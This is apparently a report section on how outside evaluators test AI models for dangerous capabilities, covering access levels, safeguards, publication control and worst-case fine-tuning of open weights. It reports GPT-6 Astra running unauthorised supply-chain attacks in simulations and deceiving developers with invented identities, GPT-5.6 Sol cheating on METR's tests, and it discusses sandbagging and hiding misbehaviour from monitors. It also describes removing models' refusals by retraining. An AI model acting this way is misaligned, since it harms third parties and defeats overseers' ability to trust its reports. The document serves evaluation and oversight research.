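Most of these distortions make a model look less capable than it is. They matter much less when assessors are testing whether the product, as sold, gives dangerous help.

Unless someone steals a closed model's weights, outsiders who want to misuse it face the same account rules, filters and refusals as an evaluator using the public interface. A model far above a capability threshold may endanger the public less than a weaker model whose safeguards are easier to bypass. How the complete system behaves may therefore be the most important thing to know about a closed model, and an evaluator who tests only a version without safeguards cannot learn this.

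A positive finding is especially strong when it comes through the public interface. If a tester with an ordinary account obtains dangerous help, that one result shows that the system can provide it and that the safeguards failed to prevent it. The developer cannot dismiss the result by saying the tester had special access.

OpenAI has relied on the difference between a model and a deployed system. In July 2026, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards as part of the test procedure, and that after retrospective testing the company believed those safeguards would have prevented the incident. Testing the model without its safeguards could not confirm that belief. Testing through the public interface could provide relevant evidence,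 but only about the current safeguards, which OpenAI has strengthened since the incident.

Showing that safeguards work is harder than showing that they fail. If an evaluator sends 300 independent dangerous requests and gets no harmful answer, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 percent. But if the true rate were 1 percent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Account bans make it harder to reach 100 attempts, so a safeguard test should measure their effect, even though they get in the way of a capability test.

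A negative finding from the public interface can support the claim that ordinary users were unlikely to get dangerous help during the test period, but it is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. A thief could run stolen weights without the filters, and some approved customers already get less restricted models, such as GPT-Rosalind-6. Anthropic likewise reserves Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved customers, while anyone can use Fable 5.1.

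### Rules and legal risks for testers

Testing a model's safeguards can break the terms a tester accepted when opening an account. Harrington and Vermeulen reviewed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that the developers might suspend researchers for running evaluations and that few had an adequate appeals process. Some developers offered safe harbours, which are promises not to pursue people who report flaws in good faith, but these might be too weak to stop legal risks from deterring research. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended broader safe harbours and faster appeals for researchers. Longpre and colleagues had also called for researchers to be protected in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

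By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had created schemes that approve certain users in advance. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply for whole teams. A more restricted tier, which OpenAI described for GPT-5.5, covers authorised offensive testing. Researchers at approved organisations may also be able to apply for access in biology. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for its Opus models. For Fable, it has said only that it plans to consider ways to open access for biology and cyberdefence research.

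These schemes reduce the risk that safeguards will interrupt legitimate work, but they protect testers much less than a general safe harbour would. The developer chooses who can join, and members of OpenAI's scheme must still follow its usage policies. Testers outside the schemes have limited ways to challenge a mistake. OpenAI accepts feedback about wrongly blocked requests, but this does not immediately lift checks on an account.

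Approval also changes what a tester can measure. A verified account may have fewer requests blocked, so its results show more of the model's ability but are a poorer guide to what ordinary customers can get. A tester who wants to know both needs results from verified and ordinary accounts.

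## Testing a closed model with the developer's cooperation

A developer can remove most of the public interface's obstacles for an evaluator it agrees to work with. Much of the outside testing of closed models happens this way. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, and METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. A cooperating developer still decides what the evaluator can see and for how long, and in many cases what the evaluator may publish.

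### Filters, refusals and raw reasoning

The simplest concession a developer can make is to switch off the filters, so that the evaluator's questions reach the model and its answers come back complete. The model still refuses what it was trained to refuse, and removing those refusals requires a helpful-only version.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company used helpful-only versions when it assessed ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Biology experts worked through their own scenarios from start to finish, then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. If the model had kept refusing, the scores would mostly have reflected its caution.

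The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that OpenAI had given the outside evaluators it listed at most helpful-only or base-model access. A base model has not yet been trained to be an assistant. This level of access is roughly AL1 in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, so a model could still conceal an ability.

Access to a model's raw reasoning partly fills that gap. OpenAI gave several organisations this access so that they could spot sandbagging that might not show in the answers. Reading the reasoning reveals sandbagging only if the model writes down what it is doing. After testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stressed the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

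### Early versions, internal evidence and time

Access to pre-release checkpoints lets evaluators start testing while the developer can still delay or change the launch, though the released model may differ from the checkpoints. The Future of Life Institute reported that evaluators of GPT-5 received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. They could therefore check whether their early findings still held for the launch candidates.

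The public may not see the results of pre-release testing until after the model launches. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch but published the results afterward. Such testing can therefore inform the developer's release decision without giving anyone else a chance to object to it.

A developer's internal evidence can explain a result or stand in for a test that the evaluator can't run. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of Anthropic's internal review, and interviewed key employees. For a later review, METR also drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on such evidence. Readers still have to trust METR on those points, and METR has to trust that Anthropic left out nothing important.

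Outside evaluators still get little time with models. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April 2026. That is no longer than the week or so that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the year before.

Some visits are longer. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks stress-testing the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. But that project tested OpenAI's monitoring, and did not have to fit into the time between a model's completion and its launch.

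Evaluators can run existing tests in a week if nothing goes wrong, but building demanding new ones takes far longer. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An evaluator who notices an unexpected ability in a checkpoint will therefore usually have to measure it with existing tests.

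### GPT-5.5 with its filters off

SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over six weekdays. OpenAI disabled the biological content filters on both, but they could still refuse requests. SecureBio ran its benchmarks on the more recent one, Checkpoint 2, and its experts talked to both. Four of the benchmarks were written tests.

| SecureBio's test | Subject | Checkpoint 2's score | Questions refused |
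|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology and troubleshooting | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Knowledge that few experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

Checkpoint 2 scored 52 percent on the virology test, higher than every expert who took it. It also beat all the experts on the other three tests, except one person who had answered only two questions. Because the checkpoint refused so few questions, these scores are a good measure of what it could do on written tests.

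The tests that required the model to carry out a task with software were less conclusive. On one DNA-design task with clear potential for misuse, Checkpoint 2 refused partly or completely in 23 percent of attempts. It also refused often on most of the nine tasks in ABLE, a test of protein design with specialised biology software. SecureBio concluded that this left too few answers to say much about the model's performance on ABLE.

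In many of the refusals, the model declined the request, offered to help with something safer, and then produced work that met some of the original task's requirements. On one ABLE task it declined in every run and still earned points. Such runs are hard to score, because counting them as zero ignores help the model gave, while dropping them discards some of the most informative evidence. A helpful-only version would probably have avoided much of this problem.

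Three scientists with doctorates also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the checkpoints. Repeated refusals made it hard for two of them to gauge the models' knowledge of the scientists' own areas of virology, where they were best qualified to judge the answers.

With the filters off, SecureBio also could not assess the safeguards that customers would face. Checkpoint 2 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, an earlier model, but SecureBio had tested GPT-5.4 with its filters on. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts after launch.

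SecureBio does not say how either checkpoint relates to the GPT-5.5 that OpenAI released. Checkpoint 2's knowledge of biology probably carried over to the released model, since a developer has little reason to remove so much of it in the final weeks. Its refusals are a less reliable guide to how the released model behaves, because developers can adjust refusals shortly before launch. The report is evidence that the checkpoint had expertise, but it doesn't establish what help a GPT-5.5 customer could get.

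### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In a supply-chain attack, a hacker plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. Several AI systems had recently attacked real outside targets this way during security tests, although nobody had told them to. AISI used its access to test whether Astra would do the same, and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

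AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other language models simulated everything it interacted with, so its actions had no effect outside the test. AISI turned off the cyber classifiers because they might have blocked the behaviour it wanted to observe.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then tightened the instructions to state that the test covered only the local systems it listed. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

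Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. In some of those cases, it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who saw only the attacks could have attributed them to a misunderstanding, but the reasoning makes that explanation less convincing.

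These percentages measure what Astra tended to do, not what it was able to do. A language model generated the simulated world's responses, so attacks that succeeded there might not work against real software. AISI's main caveat was that Astra may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently. It could have been more reckless because nothing was at stake, or more careful because it suspected a test. AISI said only that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

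AISI had good reason to accept an artificial setting. In an earlier hacking test, it had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers and given the agents live internet access to make their working conditions closer to a human attacker's. OpenAI later said that two of the 19 events identified in that evaluation involved Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. Disabling safeguards lets assessors see more clearly what a model can do, but it also removes protection for everyone the model can reach during the test.

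AISI's test on Zero Energy is better evidence of ability. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes Zero Energy as a simulated company network with no deliberately built way to break in. The models had to find a way in themselves, with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

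Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds. If its true success rate were below about 78 percent, the chance of twelve straight successes would be less than 5 percent (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). AISI also said that the models could probably do more than its results showed.

According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-launch version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. These differences do little to weaken a finding about the model's own ability, unless later training also removed some of that ability.

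### Three time horizons for one model

Even generous access does not always give outside evaluators a firm number. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and OpenAI's answers to questions about its main claims.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. Some of its submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to score it, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

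It isn't obvious how to score cheating. Suppose a model gets ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model has succeeded on 30 percent, and its time horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the figure is 80 percent and the horizon is above 20 hours. If the evaluator throws out the five tasks it cheated on, it has solved three of the remaining five, or 60 percent.

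METR's real results varied even more.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate a model's ability, because the model may have been able to solve the task properly. Counting them as successes credits the model for finding a hidden answer, which takes some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust.

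METR nevertheless said it did not believe that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement could not have supported it, and relying on this other evidence makes it less independent than METR's access suggests.

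The problems were in the tasks and the scoring, so downloadable weights alone would not have settled the matter. More time might have helped, because METR could have closed the loopholes and rerun the tasks.

METR drew some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI's monitoring and METR's tests could catch cheating and attempts to hide it, they would probably also catch something worse. But METR said it might become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It argued that testing shortly before a launch can't establish whether a model misbehaves less or just hides it better, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

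### Control over what evaluators publish

An evaluator may reach a clear result and still be unable to publish it. OpenAI has released extracts from its contracts with pre-release testers, who must submit publications for its written approval. The information they must keep confidential includes the outputs of any model or model version that OpenAI has not released to the public by the time of publication. Under another extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

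The Future of Life Institute reported that once a model was out, evaluators could publish without OpenAI's approval if they had tested the released version independently. But OpenAI does not normally release the helpful-only version, so under the contract language, results from it would stay confidential even after the launch. Those results are the most relevant to a capability threshold. An outsider with an ordinary account may therefore have more freedom to publish than an evaluator who tested the helpful-only version, but worse evidence.

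METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the Sol report and could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR understood the review to be about confidentiality and said it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. It still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A developer with the right to block publication could mislead the public even if every published report were accurate. Suppose a model is over a capability threshold, and five evaluators each have an independent 50 percent chance of detecting this. The chance that at least one of them misses it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. If the developer allowed only negative findings to appear, the public would almost certainly see at least one and never learn of any positive findings. METR's account gives no sign that OpenAI did this, but the example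 shows why readers need to know about tests that did not lead to a report.

The terms of outside testing became a public dispute in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation, cited two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies worried that evaluators working on their premises might carry secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators at work.

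Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is narrower than the approval OpenAI had described in November 2025. However, Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing a company's confidential information without its consent.

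Evaluators may also restrain themselves. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. The planned two-day visit grew to six days over three trips, and the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps. Their report praised the access they eventually got. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Contract terms cannot remove this worry as long as evaluators need an invitation from the developer.

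### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a system that gives some evaluators much more freedom. NDTV, carrying a Reuters report, described its three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None |
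| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on AI alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

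METR does not need approval to publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also reported. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, as long as it does not reveal the material. Readers of a METR report should therefore at least be able to tell where something is missing.

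This provides much of the internal access that METR had found lacking in ordinary pre-release tests. But seeing a company's systems doesn't necessarily include being free to retrain its models, and the ban on architectural details may sometimes matter. For example, anyone assessing a model's risks would want to know if a new design let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. But those inspectors have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Even government institutes depend on the developer's agreement. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing.

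Money could also influence assessors. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result.

The other partnerships are at an earlier stage. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face, among others. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two other parts of the report.

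### Claude Opus 5.5 and the CB-2 threshold

Much can still go unchecked even when a developer cooperates. For example, Anthropic has stated that Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, has not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

The claim that the model has not reached the threshold would be hard to verify even with perfect access. Written tests have known answers, but there are none for a weapon that does not exist yet, and evaluators cannot build one to see whether a design works. High scores on existing tests don't settle the question. GPT-5.5 had already outscored nearly every expert on SecureBio's written tests in April, but an expert's knowledge of established methods is not enough to invent a new weapon. Someone has to judge from indirect evidence how far a model is from being able to do that.

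METR evaluated Opus 5.5 before its launch, in partnership with Anthropic. But METR's model evaluations cover autonomous capabilities, meaning how well a model carries out long tasks by itself. A model that cannot manage a long project would be less help with a weapons programme, so a low result might offer some indirect reassurance but would not show what the model could tell a capable biologist.

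SecureBio has the right expertise, but its current review covers a risk report from August, before Opus 5.5 came out. By reviewing a chapter of the report, SecureBio can check whether Anthropic's evidence supports the company's conclusions and point out missing tests. It cannot find an ability that Anthropic's tests missed unless it can also run the model without refusals.

Anthropic sometimes assesses a new model partly by comparing it with an earlier one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk. This kind of comparison is reasonable and saves time, but if a claim about chemical and biological weapons relied on it, any mistake about the older model would carry over to the new one.

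Customers can test Opus 5.5, but a low score could reflect refusals rather than inability. A stronger outside check would need a helpful-only version, specialists who can judge original research, and several weeks. The assessors would also need the right to publish their findings. SecureBio does not yet have that right, and would need Anthropic's approval to publish a conclusion that Anthropic's reasoning about these weapons was weak. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

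## Estimating the highest capability reachable from open weights

Anyone who wants a version of Claude Opus 5.5 that doesn't refuse has to ask Anthropic for it. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can make that version, test it as much as the budget allows, and publish the results without the developer's approval. People who want to misuse the model can modify it too, so a test of open weights has to estimate how dangerous somebody could make it. The modified model may behave very differently from the released version.

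### What an evaluator can do with the weights

Downloaded weights come without the developer's hosted filters. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable it. Refusals are trained into the weights, so removing them takes some retraining. People have already done this to thousands of text models, so an evaluator may find a suitable version to download.

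The evaluator can also train the model on dangerous subjects with examples that a paid fine-tuning service would reject, and can examine its internals for knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers.

With open weights, evaluators can have a model repeat a task on their own hardware as many times as they can afford. If the model solves the task with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that succeeds once in 200 tries on average has a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300. On a public interface, usage limits and account bans could stop the evaluators long before 300 attempts.

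Wallace and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching downloaded code for flaws, because nobody sees the failures, but probably not on a live system. In biology, the researchers had the model answer multiple-choice questions many times and took the most common answer, but this did not raise its scores. A hacker can usually tell which attempt worked, whereas someone with ten different answers about a laboratory procedure can't tell which is right without trying them.

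The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the concern. Evaluators can estimate what such attackers could achieve through worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning. They retrain the model as a capable misuser might, then measure what it can do.

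### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to modify the model as a determined attacker would. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker would change the model first.

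The study assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars. This adversary could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI covered biology and hacking. It left out AI self-improvement, the third category in its framework, because it judged that gpt-oss was far from the High level in that category and that a little more training would not change this.

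The training had two aims. The first was to stop the model from refusing unsafe requests, and OpenAI reduced these refusals to near zero while preserving performance on general science questions. The second was to improve the model's skills in each dangerous field. For biology, the model practised using a web browser and trained on specialist material. For hacking, it trained on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

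OpenAI compared the retrained biology model with a helpful-only version of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High capability, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio's tests included only DeepSeek R1-0528 from these three, because the other two came out too late.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals | Compared with human experts |
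|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Lower | No clear difference | Higher |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower (experts: 54%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Clearly higher | Lower (experts: 36.4%) |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | No average given |

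The retrained model was therefore below o3 overall, but not on every measure. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio's wider assessment, which included longer design tasks and manual testing, also found that the model was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers. In the model card, o3 also ranks first on Tacit Knowledge. The model card's results are for the release version, whereas the study used a near-final checkpoint, so a one-point lead in either direction doesn't mean much.

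Retraining did little to improve the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed three points below o3's. Without hints, no model completed any of the harder exercises, which simulate attacks on whole networks. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so retraining could not raise its score by removing refusals. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or dropping a promising approach too early. Better software for keeping the model on task might therefore have helped more than extra practice at hacking.

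OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

### How much the comparisons prove

The argument that gpt-oss falls short of High relies partly on OpenAI's judgement that o3 also falls short, so a mistake about o3 would weaken the argument. The expert baselines provide a separate check, and the retrained model did not reach three of the four.

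OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what misusers could already get. Its two comparisons probably err in opposite directions on this question. The helpful-only o3 represented the most that someone could extract from a closed model by getting around its safeguards. Many misusers would get less than that from the public product, so gpt-oss might add more for them than the comparison with o3 suggests.

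OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models it compared with gpt-oss, so their scores understate what an attacker could do with them. If retraining had raised DeepSeek R1-0528's score on SecureBio's tests by five points, gpt-oss's lead would have disappeared. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation. It strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little, but it also means the study didn't measure how dangerous the best available open model could become.

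A small increase can still matter if every developer makes the same argument. Suppose the best open model is 15 points below a threshold, and each new release is 3 points better than the last. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added little, and the fifth release would reach the threshold. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend also considering a model's absolute risk.

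OpenAI, the model's developer, did the retraining itself, using its own training software, specialist data and helpful-only models, and it has kept the retrained weights private. SecureBio helped to test the result, and METR was among those who commented on the method, but OpenAI decided what the results meant. OpenAI did the study because it planned to release the model's weights, but the work came before the release and didn't depend on it. A developer could do the same with a closed model or let an outside evaluator do it.

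### Testing whether Evo 2 lacked what its developers left out

In another case, outsiders estimated how capable an open-weight model could become. The model, Evo 2, is trained on genetic sequences rather than text. To limit misuse, its developers left out of the training data the viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants). They then found that the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, which suggested that the exclusion had worked.

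Researchers from Scale AI, Princeton University, SecureBio and other organisations tested this with a set of evaluations called BioRiskEval (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*). One evaluation measures the correlation between a model's ranking of mutations and the ranking from laboratory measurements, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly.

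| How the researchers got the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| From the model as released | 0.034 |
| After retraining | 0.164 |
| From the released model's internal states, without retraining | 0.159 |

Retraining brought Evo 2 close to ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. The result from the internal states is more surprising because it suggests the released model already held useful information that its ordinary predictions didn't reveal. An evaluator limited to those predictions would have seen only the 0.034 and might have agreed that the ability was missing.

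The recovery was only partial. Retraining on some viruses readily improved the model's performance on close relatives it had not been trained on, but improved it much less on more distant groups.

The predictions were also poor in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in the rankings. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describe this accuracy as far too low for reliable malicious use. The model predicted viral severity better, with a correlation of up to 0.46, but that test covered only influenza A.

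Some of the signal may not reflect biological knowledge. As a control, the researchers ran the internal-state test on a Llama text model that had not been trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2 did 52.8 percent better, which implies a correlation of about 0.10 for Llama. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model can do well on some tests of this kind using only simple features, such as a sequence's length. Evo 2's advantage over the control is probably a better measure of what it had learned than its full score.

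BioRiskEval therefore provides good evidence that leaving out the data did not reliably remove the ability, but no evidence that Evo 2 reaches a capability threshold. The first finding is still useful because developers make similar claims about other models. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half, but found no clear difference in biology performance between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced a language model's knowledge of biological risks, and suggest that the details of the filtering may matter. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore not enough to show that an ability is missing, and outsiders can check this properly only if they have the weights.

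### Too little effort and too much practice

Worst-case fine-tuning can miss an ability if the evaluator doesn't try hard enough. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their own study may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and they did not put back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues found that this method failed to recover hidden abilities in their experiments, although they had deliberately trained their models to resist it.

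Retraining can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the training material resembles the test, the model may learn the test's style or even its answers without getting much better at the task. If retraining raises a score by 15 points on a test much like the training material, but by only 3 points on a new test of the same skill, the 3-point increase is the better guide to what a misuser would gain.

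OpenAI faced this problem in both fields. The hacking model had trained on high-school and college-level challenges, so OpenAI judged it on professional ones and blocked websites that contained solutions. The biology model had practised finding deliberate mistakes in laboratory procedures, which is also what ProtocolQA tests. TroubleshootingBench partly solved this because scientists wrote it from procedures that are not available online, so the facts were new to the model, although it was still familiar with the type of question.

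Too much practice for a test is less of a problem when the finding is negative. The retraining of gpt-oss included practice for these tests, but the model was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes, so the practice can't explain that result. If it had beaten them, OpenAI would have needed further tests to show that the skill was real.

A retrained model's score shows only that the weights can reach at least that level of capability. Treating the score as the worst case requires a separate judgement that nobody else is likely to do much better. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that simulated attacks on the weights give tighter upper bounds on a model's dangerous ability than ordinary tests do, but those bounds also depend on this judgement. For gpt-oss, the judgement rests on OpenAI's expertise and the quality of its training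 methods, which few attackers could match in 2025.

### A claim about every later version

Many people can modify open weights after the evaluator has finished, and this is the main objection to treating open release as a source of credible negative findings. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer must assess a whole range of possible later versions, including the most capable one that a well-resourced group could produce. If *T* is the threshold, the claim that the weights are below it becomes:

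for every possible modification *m*, the ability of the model after *m* is less than *T*.

One success proves that an open-weight model can be given a dangerous capability, but a failed attempt rules out very little, because another method might work. Casper and colleagues say that testing every kind of tampering would take a prohibitive amount of computing. For example, if a retraining run involves five choices, such as the training data and how long to train, with four options for each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible runs. At $10,000 each, testing them all would cost over $10 million. That would cover only one kind of retraining, and people can also merge the model with others or edit its weights directly.

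People who have a model's weights can make the model more useful without changing them. In one experiment described by Casper and colleagues, a model that had never learned about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. A search tool released in 2027 could therefore outdate a 2026 assessment that found no dangerous capability in the weights.

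Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of people who might misuse open weights, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. An evaluator can't assess the risk from each group separately, because if even one skilled group publishes its modified version, ordinary users can download it.

A developer of a closed model can rely partly on its safeguards because outsiders can't retrain the model freely, and the developer can respond if someone finds a new way to misuse it. Tse and colleagues therefore propose that open-weight models should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability, and that estimates of the remaining risk should include more uncertainty. The proposal is more persuasive because Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, develops open-weight models and would be restricting its own releases.

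However, the objection partly compares two different claims. Safeguards can support the claim that a product is safe to offer, but not that the model is below High. To show that a closed model is below High, an outside evaluator also has to consider retraining, since a thief could retrain stolen weights.

A closed model still has an advantage because a negative finding about it has to hold only until the developer's next review, provided nobody steals the weights. If the weights are public, the finding has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

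### Stating the adversary and the budget

No evaluator can show that a model would stay below a threshold whatever anyone did to it. The usual reply to the objection is to make a narrower claim:

for every modification *m* available to a stated adversary with budget *B*, the ability of the model after *m* is less than *T*.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing the adversary's technical skill, knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would write this description before testing, as medical researchers set out their analysis before a trial. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss a worrying result by deciding afterwards that only an unrealistically capable attacker would achieve it.

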